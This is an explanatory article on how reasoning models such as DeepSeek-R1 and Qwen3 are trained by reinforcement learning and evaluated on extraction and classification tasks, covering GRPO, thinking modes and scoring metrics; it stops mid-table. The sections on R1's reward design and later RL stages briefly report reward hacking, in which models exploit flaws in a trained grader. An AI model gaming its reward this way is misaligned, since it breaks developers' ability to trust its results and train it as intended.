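# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1, and how they are evaluated on extraction tasks

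## Extraction tasks, reasoning models and how answers are scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it gives its answer. Developers built such models for hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming, where the extra writing helps. People also use them for narrow, clerical tasks, such as sorting documents into categories, checking whether a patient's record mentions a symptom, or copying drug names and doses from free text into a table. It is much less clear whether long reasoning helps with these tasks. Testing this also takes a lot of computation, because a model may write hundreds or thousands of words to reach a one-word answer.

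### From next-token prediction to long chains of thought

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to Qwen (2025). To write, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again for the next, so every extra token of output requires another round of computation.

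Training comes in stages. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, treat the stages as variations on one operation: take a piece of text and adjust the model so that each token in it becomes more probable, or less, by an amount that depends on a weight. For an answer y to a prompt x, the adjustment follows the average over all tokens t of

w(t) · ∇ log p( y(t) | x, the tokens of y before t ),

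where ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the model's parameters and w(t) is the weight. In pre-training the text is an enormous corpus, about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and every token has a weight of 1. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has had no practice in following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the weight at 1 and replaces the corpus with a curated set of prompts and good answers, which the model learns to imitate.

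In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers it writes itself, and each answer is weighted according to the reward it earned. That reward can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a simple check that the final number matches the reference or that the code passes its tests. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Qwen3 both used checks of this sort in their RL training, with an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

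A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as ordinary tokens, each of which becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. Users could get one from older models by adding "think step by step" to a prompt, a trick that Willison traces to a May 2022 paper in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. A reasoning model needs no such prompt because RL has trained it to write long chains of thought by default. The first widely known reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*.

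A reasoning model usually writes its working between special tags, separate from its answer. The tagged text is called the reasoning trace, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI chose to hide o1's raw trace from users, whereas anyone can read R1's. According to its current developer guide, OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even when they are hidden, and a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

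### Three tasks on one sentence

Take an invented line from a medical note: "Pt reports 3 falls since starting zolpidem 10 mg nightly; denies head injury." (Zolpidem is a sleeping pill.)

- **Choosing a label.** The prompt lists a fixed set, say *medication problem*, *infection*, *injury* and *routine follow-up*, and asks for the one that fits best. The expected answer is probably *medication problem*. The note never uses those words, so the model has to connect the falls with the new drug.
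- **Answering yes or no to "does this record state X?"** For X = "the patient has fallen", the answer is yes. For X = "the patient injured their head", it is no, even though the words "head injury" are there. For X = "the patient broke a hip", it is also no, for the quite different reason that the note is silent on the matter. A scheme with only two answers merges the denial with the silence.
- **Returning entities or a filled record.** Here the model copies out pieces of the text and gives each a type: drug, *zolpidem*; dose, *10 mg*; frequency, *nightly*; event, *fall*; count, *3*. It may also have to return relations, such as *fall – began after – zolpidem*, or fit everything into a form whose fields the prompt dictates.

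Classification assigns labels from a fixed set, while extraction finds stated facts and returns them as labels, pieces of text or fields. The yes-or-no task is both, since it extracts a fact by choosing between two labels. All three tasks have short answers. Even the filled record is only a few dozen tokens long, so when thinking is enabled, the reasoning trace can make up nearly all of the output.

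### Counting hits and misses

Scoring starts from reference answers, which human annotators usually supply. Suppose annotators have read 1,000 notes and marked 100 as stating a fall and 20 as stating a head injury, and a model has answered both yes-or-no questions for every note. Each answer is a true positive (TP, a correct yes), a false positive (FP, a wrong yes), a false negative (FN, a wrong no) or a true negative (TN, a correct no). The counts below are invented.

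| Fact | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 80 | 40 | 20 | 860 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.044 |
| Head injury | 4 | 4 | 16 | 976 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| Both, pooled | 84 | 44 | 36 | 1,836 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.023 |

For falls the figures work out as follows.

- Precision is the share of reported items that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 120 = 0.67.
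- Recall is the share of true items that the model found: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 220 = 0.73. A harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by saying yes to everything.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives that the model wrongly reported as positive: FP / (FP + TN) = 40 / 900 = 0.044.

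False alarms worsen both precision and FPR, but precision is calculated over the notes where the model reports a fall, and FPR over the notes without one. This model's FPR is only 4.4%, but a third of the falls it reported never happened. The two metrics differ this much because notes without a fall outnumber notes with one by nine to one, and the gap widens as the fact being extracted becomes rarer.

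When a task has several facts or labels, their results can be combined into a single F1 in two ways. Micro F1 pools the counts and then applies the formula, which gives 168 / (168 + 44 + 36) = 0.68. Macro F1 computes a score for each fact and averages them, which gives (0.73 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.51. Both scores describe the same model. Micro F1 mostly reflects the common fact, on which the model does tolerably well, while macro F1 weights the common and rare facts equally. If a paper reports only one of them, readers can't see how much the weighting affects the score.

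Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a worse measure than either for rare facts. On head injuries this model gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, or 98%, but so would a program that always printed "no".

When every document gets exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so micro precision, micro recall, micro F1 and accuracy are all equal. Reporting macro F1 as well adds information. Entity extraction has no sensible count of true negatives, because nobody can list all the pieces of text that a model correctly left out. Extraction papers therefore tend to report precision, recall and F1 without an FPR. Their results also depend on the matching rule. If the reference has *zolpidem* and the model returns *zolpidem 10 mg*, strict matching counts one false positive and one false negative, while lenient matching counts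 a true positive.

### Thinking on and thinking off

The cleanest way to learn what a trace contributes is to run the same model with the trace (thinking on) and without it (thinking off). Evaluators usually turn thinking off with an empty thinking block, a method that depends on how chat models receive their input.

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where each turn begins. Software called a chat template assembles that text and stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. With thinking on, Qwen3 writes an opening tag, its reasoning trace, a closing tag and then the answer. With thinking off, the template itself adds the opening tag, a blank line and the closing tag, so the model starts at a point where its training examples go straight to the answer. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat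 Template Teaches Us* (2025) reproduces the few lines of code that do this. QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen3's developer, had a template that opened a thinking block in every conversation, which forced a trace each time.

Qwen3 responds to the empty block because, after the RL stage, its developers fine-tuned the large models on a mixture of examples with traces and examples with an empty thinking block. The smaller models learned both modes from the large ones, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). The developers found that the mixture also gave them an intermediate mode without further training. They could cut a trace off at a chosen length, insert a sentence saying that time was short, and still get an answer.

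The trick works even on a model without that preparation. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained by SFT on its outputs, and filled its thinking block with a single sentence: "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did as well as with a full trace while writing 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On mathematics and coding, it mostly fell behind when it had one attempt per problem and caught up when it had many. After the dummy block, it still wrote out a step-by-step solution rather than only an answer.

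That last detail is a general weakness of the method. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. With thinking on, it got 63% right and averaged 11,394 tokens per answer. With thinking off, it got 24% right and still averaged 4,062 tokens, more than twice as many as an ordinary non-reasoning model of similar size, with "wait" and "hmm" scattered through the answers. They also had another model judge thinking-off answers from three sizes of Qwen3 on three benchmarks, and it found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of them.

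How often models reason visibly in their answers with thinking turned off depends heavily on the form of the question, which helps anyone studying narrow tasks. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with thinking off, or at its minimum where it could not be turned off, and counted the answers that contained at least one visible step of inference. The share was 5% on yes-or-no questions, 46% on multiple choice and 99.7% on open-ended problems. Adding an instruction to answer directly, without any reasoning, cut these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. Accuracy hardly changed on yes-or-no questions but fell by about 15 percentage points on open-ended problems.

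They also put the same questions to Qwen3-32B in different forms with thinking off. The responses contained only the answer 10.5% of the time for multiple-choice questions, 62.5% when the model was asked to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and never for open questions. So turning thinking off comes close to removing the reasoning when the task is "does this record state X?", but when the task is to choose a label, it does so only with a firm instruction. The open questions were mathematics problems, where the model had to work out a value that was not in the prompt. Filling in a record is also open-ended, but may well not need such working when the value, such as a dose, is already in the note. A study that compares the two modes on extraction should report output lengths for both, so that readers can see whether the modes differed in how much the model reasoned.

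Reasoning models may skip reasoning even when thinking is enabled. In the notes accompanying R1, DeepSeek warned that its models sometimes respond to certain queries with an empty thinking block, which can hurt performance. Many current Claude models may also return no thinking block on simple requests, according to *Troubleshooting thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

Researchers often cannot compare the newest closed models with thinking on and off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable thinking, though the smaller Haiku 5.5 still allows it at most effort settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol do not accept an effort level of "none". DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents a switch that is on by default but that users can turn off. For closed flagship models, researchers can usually compare only more thinking with less, and clean on/off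 evidence comes mostly from open models such as Qwen3.

### Why the question is open

There is a simple case for expecting little from a trace on these tasks. The answer to "what dose?" is already in the note, and the model has only to find it and copy it. Reasoning training, meanwhile, concentrated on problems where the answer has to be worked out. Qwen's account of its own data is unusually explicit here. Its starting set for long reasoning covered mathematics, code, logic and science, and the team removed every question that an earlier Qwen model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. The RL stage that followed used just 3,995 questions with automatic checks, chosen to be as hard as the model could still learn from. "Does this note mention a fall?" is very nearly the kind of question that the filter threw out. (A later RL stage did cover more than 20 kinds of task, instruction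 following among them.)

Similarly, in OpenAI's early tests, human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, the first public version of o1, to the older GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural language tasks. OpenAI's current guide still lists classification as a common use for the reasoning effort setting "none", which its newest flagship model no longer supports.

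Reasoning may still help, because real records are seldom as tidy as a sentence about zolpidem. A fall mentioned in a record may have happened to the patient's mother, or ten years ago, or may only be a risk the doctor listed. Annotation guidelines can run to pages of conditions and exceptions, and applying them in order takes a short chain of reasoning, which the model can work through in its trace. But the model may also reason its way from a correct first reading to a wrong one, and we can't tell from the training described above which effect is larger.

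*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. Thinking did not raise accuracy and often lowered it. It also made answers more than 100 times slower, at 7.9 to 37 seconds per question, so the runs with thinking turned on covered only 10% of the test data. The task requires more than extraction, because the model must know a long list of codes that the description does not contain. A wrong code may therefore come from a failure to recall it rather than from misreading the description.

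## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 were trained

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same base model. R1-Zero learned to reason by RL alone. R1, the more widely used model, went through two rounds of SFT and two of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how both were trained, including the prompt, the rewards and the hourly price of the chips.

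### From a question to a reward

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual next step, SFT on good answers written by people. It suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because a written solution usually omits the checking and second thoughts that went into it.

A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek needed a prompt whose likely continuation was a reasoned answer. Its template, a few sentences long, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a question before answering. The template specifies one pair of tags for the thinking and another for the answer, inserts the question, and ends where the assistant's reply should start. It contains no advice on how to reason.

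DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for its RL stages: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. Software can check every answer, so the set contains no mathematical proofs. The science questions come closest to classification, since the model picks one of four to eight options, but picking correctly requires some knowledge of chemistry or biology. The prompts are short, averaging 122 tokens in mathematics and about 420 in logic, whereas an extraction prompt may contain a whole discharge letter.

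The reward gives equal weight to accuracy, which is the automatic check on the final answer or code, and format, which checks that the reasoning sits inside its tags. The quality of the reasoning has no effect, so a muddled trace that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as a clear one. DeepSeek tried using a trained model to grade individual reasoning steps but gave it up, partly because a model in a long RL run learns to exploit flaws in such a grader, a failure known as reward hacking.

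### The GRPO update

For each question the model writes 16 answers, sampled at random so that they differ. GRPO then turns each answer's reward r into an advantage A by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A(i) = ( r(i) − mean(r) ) / std(r),

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the rewards of that group. Here is an invented group of four answers instead of 16:

| Answer | Correct | Tags in place | Reward | Advantage |
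|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| C | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4) = 0.71, so answer A's advantage is (2 − 1) / 0.71 = +1.41. GRPO uses the advantage as the weight w(t) in the previous section's general training formula, so it makes every token of answer A more probable and every token of answer D less probable. It does not adjust B and C, even though C is correct, because their rewards equal the mean.

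If all four answers earn the same reward, whether 2 or 0, none deviates from the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from questions whose sampled answers earn different rewards.

Once the model has learned to use the tags, only accuracy varies. If a share p of the group is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). If one answer out of 16 is right, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. With eight right, the advantages are +1 and −1. With 15 right, each right answer gets +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. An easy question about a simple medical note, which a good model answers correctly 16 times out of 16, would therefore provide no training signal. This affects attempts to train models on extraction,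 which a later section covers.

The advantages enter the objective that training maximises. For each answer, the objective is

min( ρ(i) · A(i), clip(ρ(i), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A(i) ) − β · KL(i),

averaged over the group and over questions. The ratio ρ(i) is the probability that the model now assigns to the answer, divided by the probability it assigned when it wrote the answer. The two differ because DeepSeek generated answers in bulk, 8,192 at a time, and used them for 16 successive updates, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last of them. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = +1.41, for example, the first term grows until the answer is 1.2 times as probable as it was, then stays flat at 1.69, and the update stops pushing. DeepSeek's own setting was far looser. In R1's first RL stage ε was 10, because a low value cut off the updates for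 many tokens and hurt performance, although a high one risked making training unstable.

The last term keeps the model near a reference model, which is a frozen copy from earlier in training:

KL(i) = s(i) − ln s(i) − 1, where s(i) = (probability under the reference model) / (probability under the current model).

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It equals 0.31 when the reference model gives an answer twice the probability that the current model does, and 0.19 when it gives half. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty small, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. These settings let the model move far from its starting point, but only gradually.

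GRPO computes the ratios token by token but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related training methods, lists this as a limitation because a single reward for a whole answer makes it very hard to tell which tokens contributed to it. If a 5,000-token trace goes wrong at token 4,000, training also lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake.

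The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. That model is usually about as large as the first, and the prediction is hard when a long trace may later reverse its earlier steps. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing each answer's reward with the group average instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and came close to it after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is thus that it takes less compute to run and less effort to tune.

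### What the run produced

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers per problem raised it to 86.7%.

The traces grew longer throughout the run, although the reward did not depend on length. Presumably longer traces reached the right answer more often, so GRPO made them more probable. Part of the growth came from DeepSeek raising the cap on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

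Guo and colleagues also counted ten words in the traces that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many late in training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They present this as evidence that the model learns forms of reflection at particular stages. The length cap rose around the same time as the spike, so allowing longer traces may have contributed.

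Most of the gain came on hard problems. On MATH, a benchmark that grades problems by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer but also repetitive, and AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Models of 32 billion parameters or more did improve.

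### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

R1-Zero was trained without SFT, but its base model had already been trained on many examples of reasoning. According to Guo and colleagues, the pre-training data contained so much mathematics and code that it must have included many worked reasoning traces, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

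DeepSeek ran a control experiment on an older model, Qwen2-Math-7B. It came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it cannot have learned from the traces of reasoning models. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. Copying from reasoning models is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The model may still have learned from ordinary worked solutions, since a model built for mathematics will have been trained on many of them. That may also be why this 7-billion-parameter model improved when DeepSeek's earlier one did not.

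In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows the share of problems the model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

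On every mathematics benchmark tested, the RL-trained model did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base model overtook it once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Because so many attempts could produce lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could still solve in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model choose its good lines of reasoning more often, but adds no new ones and loses a few. Distillation from a stronger model did let the smaller model solve problems it could not solve before.

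*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Other researchers have since produced counterexamples. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test puzzles of one family, with 128 attempts at each, and solved all 100 after RL in several stages. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for models that take images as well as text, on spatial tasks that the untrained model failed however often it tried. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, the kind that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.)

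These results are easier to reconcile given that GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group gets the same reward, as happens when all are wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress when the base model never produces a correct answer. Training in stages can avoid this problem if an earlier stage enables the model to produce some correct answers. The length of training may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that once a model has settled on the tokens it already favoured, further training can begin to raise the probability of tokens that were initially unlikely but lead to good answers.

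R1-Zero fits the more modest account reasonably well, since its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. But Yue and colleagues tested mathematics models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and their result may not carry over to a model with 671 billion. The dispute matters less for extraction than for mathematics, because users normally ask once and need the first answer to be right. RL raised first-attempt accuracy in these mathematics experiments. Pass@k would be useless for extraction anyway, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries.

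### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

1. Cold-start SFT. DeepSeek collected several thousand reasoning questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model made from the same base, tidied them up. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style to serve as models for the rest and checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set. R1's habit of reasoning in the first person comes from here. Guo and colleagues say that the motive was mainly the user's experience, and they warn that the style may win trust that the model has not earned.
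2. First RL stage. This used GRPO and the same kind of rewards as R1-Zero, plus a language reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the intended language.
3. Second SFT stage. DeepSeek sampled many answers from the model that the previous stage had produced and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, factual questions and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again from the start on the whole set.
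4. Second RL stage. This ran for 1,700 steps and mixed the rule-based rewards with scores from two trained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 steps because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

Because training restarted in the third stage, R1 inherited the earlier models' reasoning through their written answers. It contains none of R1-Zero's RL-trained parameters.

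In the table below, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are the models produced by the first, second and third training stages. IF-Eval is the percentage of prompts for which a model obeyed every checkable instruction about its output, such as a length limit. DROP consists of questions about a passage of text, with answers scored by F1. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
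|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| DROP | 89.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

RL alone made the model worse at following instructions, lowering its score from the base model's 58.6 to 46.6. Later stages raised the score to 83.3 for R1, still slightly below V3, which does not produce a long reasoning trace. These scores matter for tasks that require output in a fixed format. GPQA fell from 75.8 for R1-Zero to 71.5 for R1. Most of that loss came in the cold-start stage, which also cut AIME from 77.9 to 59.0. Guo and colleagues attribute the cold-start drop to the small size of the dataset used in that stage. Later stages recovered all of the AIME loss but only part of the GPQA loss.

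DROP is the benchmark in the table closest to extraction. A typical question gives a report of a football game and asks how many yards a player threw, so the answer is usually in the passage or takes a little counting. R1 scored 92.2, up from 89.1 for R1-Zero, which had gained almost nothing over the base model. R1 finished only 0.6 points above V3, compared with a 40-point gap on AIME. Scores around 90 leave less room to improve, and DeepSeek tested DROP with three worked examples in the prompt, which may have understated R1's ability because worked examples tend to hurt its performance. Even so, these figures give no evidence that reasoning training did much to improve finding an answer in a text.

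### What "DeepSeek-R1" refers to

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason purely by RL, without SFT, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Papers that apply R1 to other fields sometimes confuse the two, which is easy to do because the models share a name and the abstract of DeepSeek's paper emphasizes pure RL. Between its RL stages, R1 trained on about 805,000 example answers, of which three quarters were mathematics and code and about 178,000 were general. R1's results at labelling documents, good or bad, therefore reflect this mixture and can't be attributed to RL alone. A researcher who wanted to study pure RL would have to use R1-Zero, whose weights DeepSeek has also released, but which has trouble following instructions.

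R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most research groups to run on their own machines, so many studies use one of six smaller models that DeepSeek released under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning existing models, two from Meta's Llama family and four from Qwen, on the same set of about 800,000 examples, and did not train them with RL. A study that reports results for "DeepSeek-R1 8B" has therefore tested a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to imitate R1's kind of answer, rather than R1 itself.

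Imitation worked very well for mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale RL without distillation scored 47.0%. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. But the two smallest distilled models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics and were then trained mostly on mathematics and code, so a poor result from either on clinical notes is little evidence of how the full R1 would do. Comparing a distilled model with its starting model is more informative, because it shows what training on long traces did to a model that could already read text.

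### Limits that DeepSeek reported

Guo and colleagues list several limits of R1 that directly affect extraction. They describe its structured output, meaning answers in a fixed form such as a filled record, as weaker than that of existing models, and they expected to fix this in the next version by rewarding structured output in RL. They also found R1 sensitive to the wording of prompts. Adding worked examples consistently lowered its scores, so they recommend a zero-shot prompt that describes the problem and specifies the output format. Extraction studies often include a few annotated examples to show the model where an entity begins and ends, so giving R1 and an ordinary model the same few-shot prompt may handicap R1. Testing each model with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts would show how much the prompt matters.

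Guo and colleagues found that R1 also overthinks simple questions, although its traces are shorter for easier problems. Most single extraction questions are simple in this sense. On competition problems from 2024, the traces averaged 8,793 tokens, ranging from under 7,000 for the easier problems to over 18,000 for the hardest, and a sum like 1 + 1 took fewer than 100. DeepSeek had encouraged this variation by putting short traces for simple sums into the cold-start data. In the second SFT set, it left out the trace altogether for trivial messages such as "hello", which may help explain why R1 sometimes responds with an empty thinking block.

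For some of the general examples in the second SFT set, DeepSeek had V3 write a trace before the answer, and human annotators checked the results. Guo and colleagues report that these traces helped the model pick up format constraints and work out what users wanted. If so, a trace might help a model follow a long, detailed annotation guideline even when the fact itself is easy to find.

### Cost, and the recipe in 2026

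The paper's supplement puts the cost of training at $294,000, assuming each H800 graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. This figure became public with the peer-reviewed version of the paper in Nature. R1-Zero took 101,000 processor hours ($202,000), the SFT data 5,000 hours ($10,000) and R1 itself 41,000 hours ($82,000). The total excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's cost table also omits the earlier trial runs on smaller models.

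DeepSeek still uses GRPO, but in a different place. For the V4 models of 2026, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it first trains more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, for programming and so on, each by SFT followed by GRPO. It then merges them into a single model by on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed RL stage of its earlier models. The merged model, called the student, writes its own answers. For each token, training compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the relevant specialist and pulls the two together. The quantity that it minimises is

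Σ w(i) · KL( student ‖ specialist i ),

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions and w(i) is the weight of each specialist. In the distillation behind the small R1 models, the student copied finished answers. Here the specialist corrects what the student itself would have written, and it does so at every token, whereas GRPO supplies one number for the whole answer.

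DeepSeek also controlled the length of V4's traces during training. The model has one mode without thinking and two with different amounts of it, and DeepSeek trained each mode with its own length penalty and limit. How long such a model reasons about an easy question is thus partly its developers' choice. For small classification jobs inside its chat service, such as identifying the subject area of a user's message, DeepSeek trained the model to respond without a trace to a special marker placed directly after the message. DeepSeek says it did this for speed.

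*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a model that followed in September was trained with the same sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, with no new algorithm. The changes were in the data, mostly more and larger sets of automatically generated tasks for agents, which are models that carry out long jobs with tools. Findings from 2025 about R1 therefore describe an early version of DeepSeek's recipe, and the changes since then affect trace length in particular.

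The model names in DeepSeek's paid service have referred to different models over time. "deepseek-reasoner" originally meant R1, but by the time of the experiments in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), both that name and "deepseek-chat" referred to V4-Flash, the smaller of the V4 models. If a study gives only one of these names and no access date, readers can't tell which model it tested.

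## What a long chain of thought does to classification accuracy

A model that answers directly gives every label a probability and returns the most probable one. A reasoning model writes a trace first and then chooses a label with the trace in front of it. If x is the prompt, z the trace and y the label, the direct answer is

the y with the highest p( y | x ),

while the reasoning model's answer comes from two steps:

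z ~ p( z | x ), then y ~ p( y | x, z ),

where ~ means "sampled from". The second step conditions on whatever the first produced, so a trace can add evidence that the direct answer missed, or carry an early mistake forward into the label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is labelling the note about falls on zolpidem from the first section. In 80% of the traces it might write, it connects the falls with the new drug and then answers *medication problem* 95% of the time. In the other 20%, it focuses on the words "head injury" and then gives that answer 10% of the time. Its chance of the right label is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If the direct answer favoured *medication problem*, even narrowly, it was right every time, and reasoning makes the model wrong in 22% of runs. If the direct answer narrowly favoured *injury*, it was wrong every time, and reasoning makes the model right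 in 78% of runs. Sampling five traces and taking a majority vote would raise 78% to about 93%, but would take five times the compute.

A model's chain of thought is not independent of its direct answer, because the same model produces both. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model already leans strongly towards one answer, it mostly gives that answer with or without a chain of thought. A chain of thought should therefore change labels mainly on texts where the model had no strong leaning.

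### Seven strategies on five datasets

The broadest test so far comes from Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*. They gave nine models, four small and five large, the same zero-shot classification prompts under seven strategies:

- a direct answer
- an ordinary chain of thought, prompted with "Let's think step by step"
- a majority vote over several such chains
- tree of thoughts, which branches into alternative partial lines of reasoning and scores them
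- graph of thoughts, which can also merge branches
- bagging of cues, which votes over short independent fragments of reasoning
- long chain of thought

Two of the datasets have fairly objective labels: AG News (four news topics) and TREC-QC (what type of answer a question calls for). Three have more subjective labels: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), SemEval-2018 (irony in tweets) and iSarcasmEval (sarcasm in tweets). The plan was to run every combination five times. Many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and the gains on large models were typically 1 to 3%, according to the abstract.

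A chain of thought raised some individual scores and lowered others. It raised GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 on AG News from 82.75 to 86.73, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on irony from 70.19 to 61.97. Tree of thoughts lowered scores the most on objective labels, cutting GPT-4o-mini's to 47.95 on AG News.

Averaging each large model's macro F1 over the five datasets gives a steadier picture.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Vote over chains | Long chain of thought |
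|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
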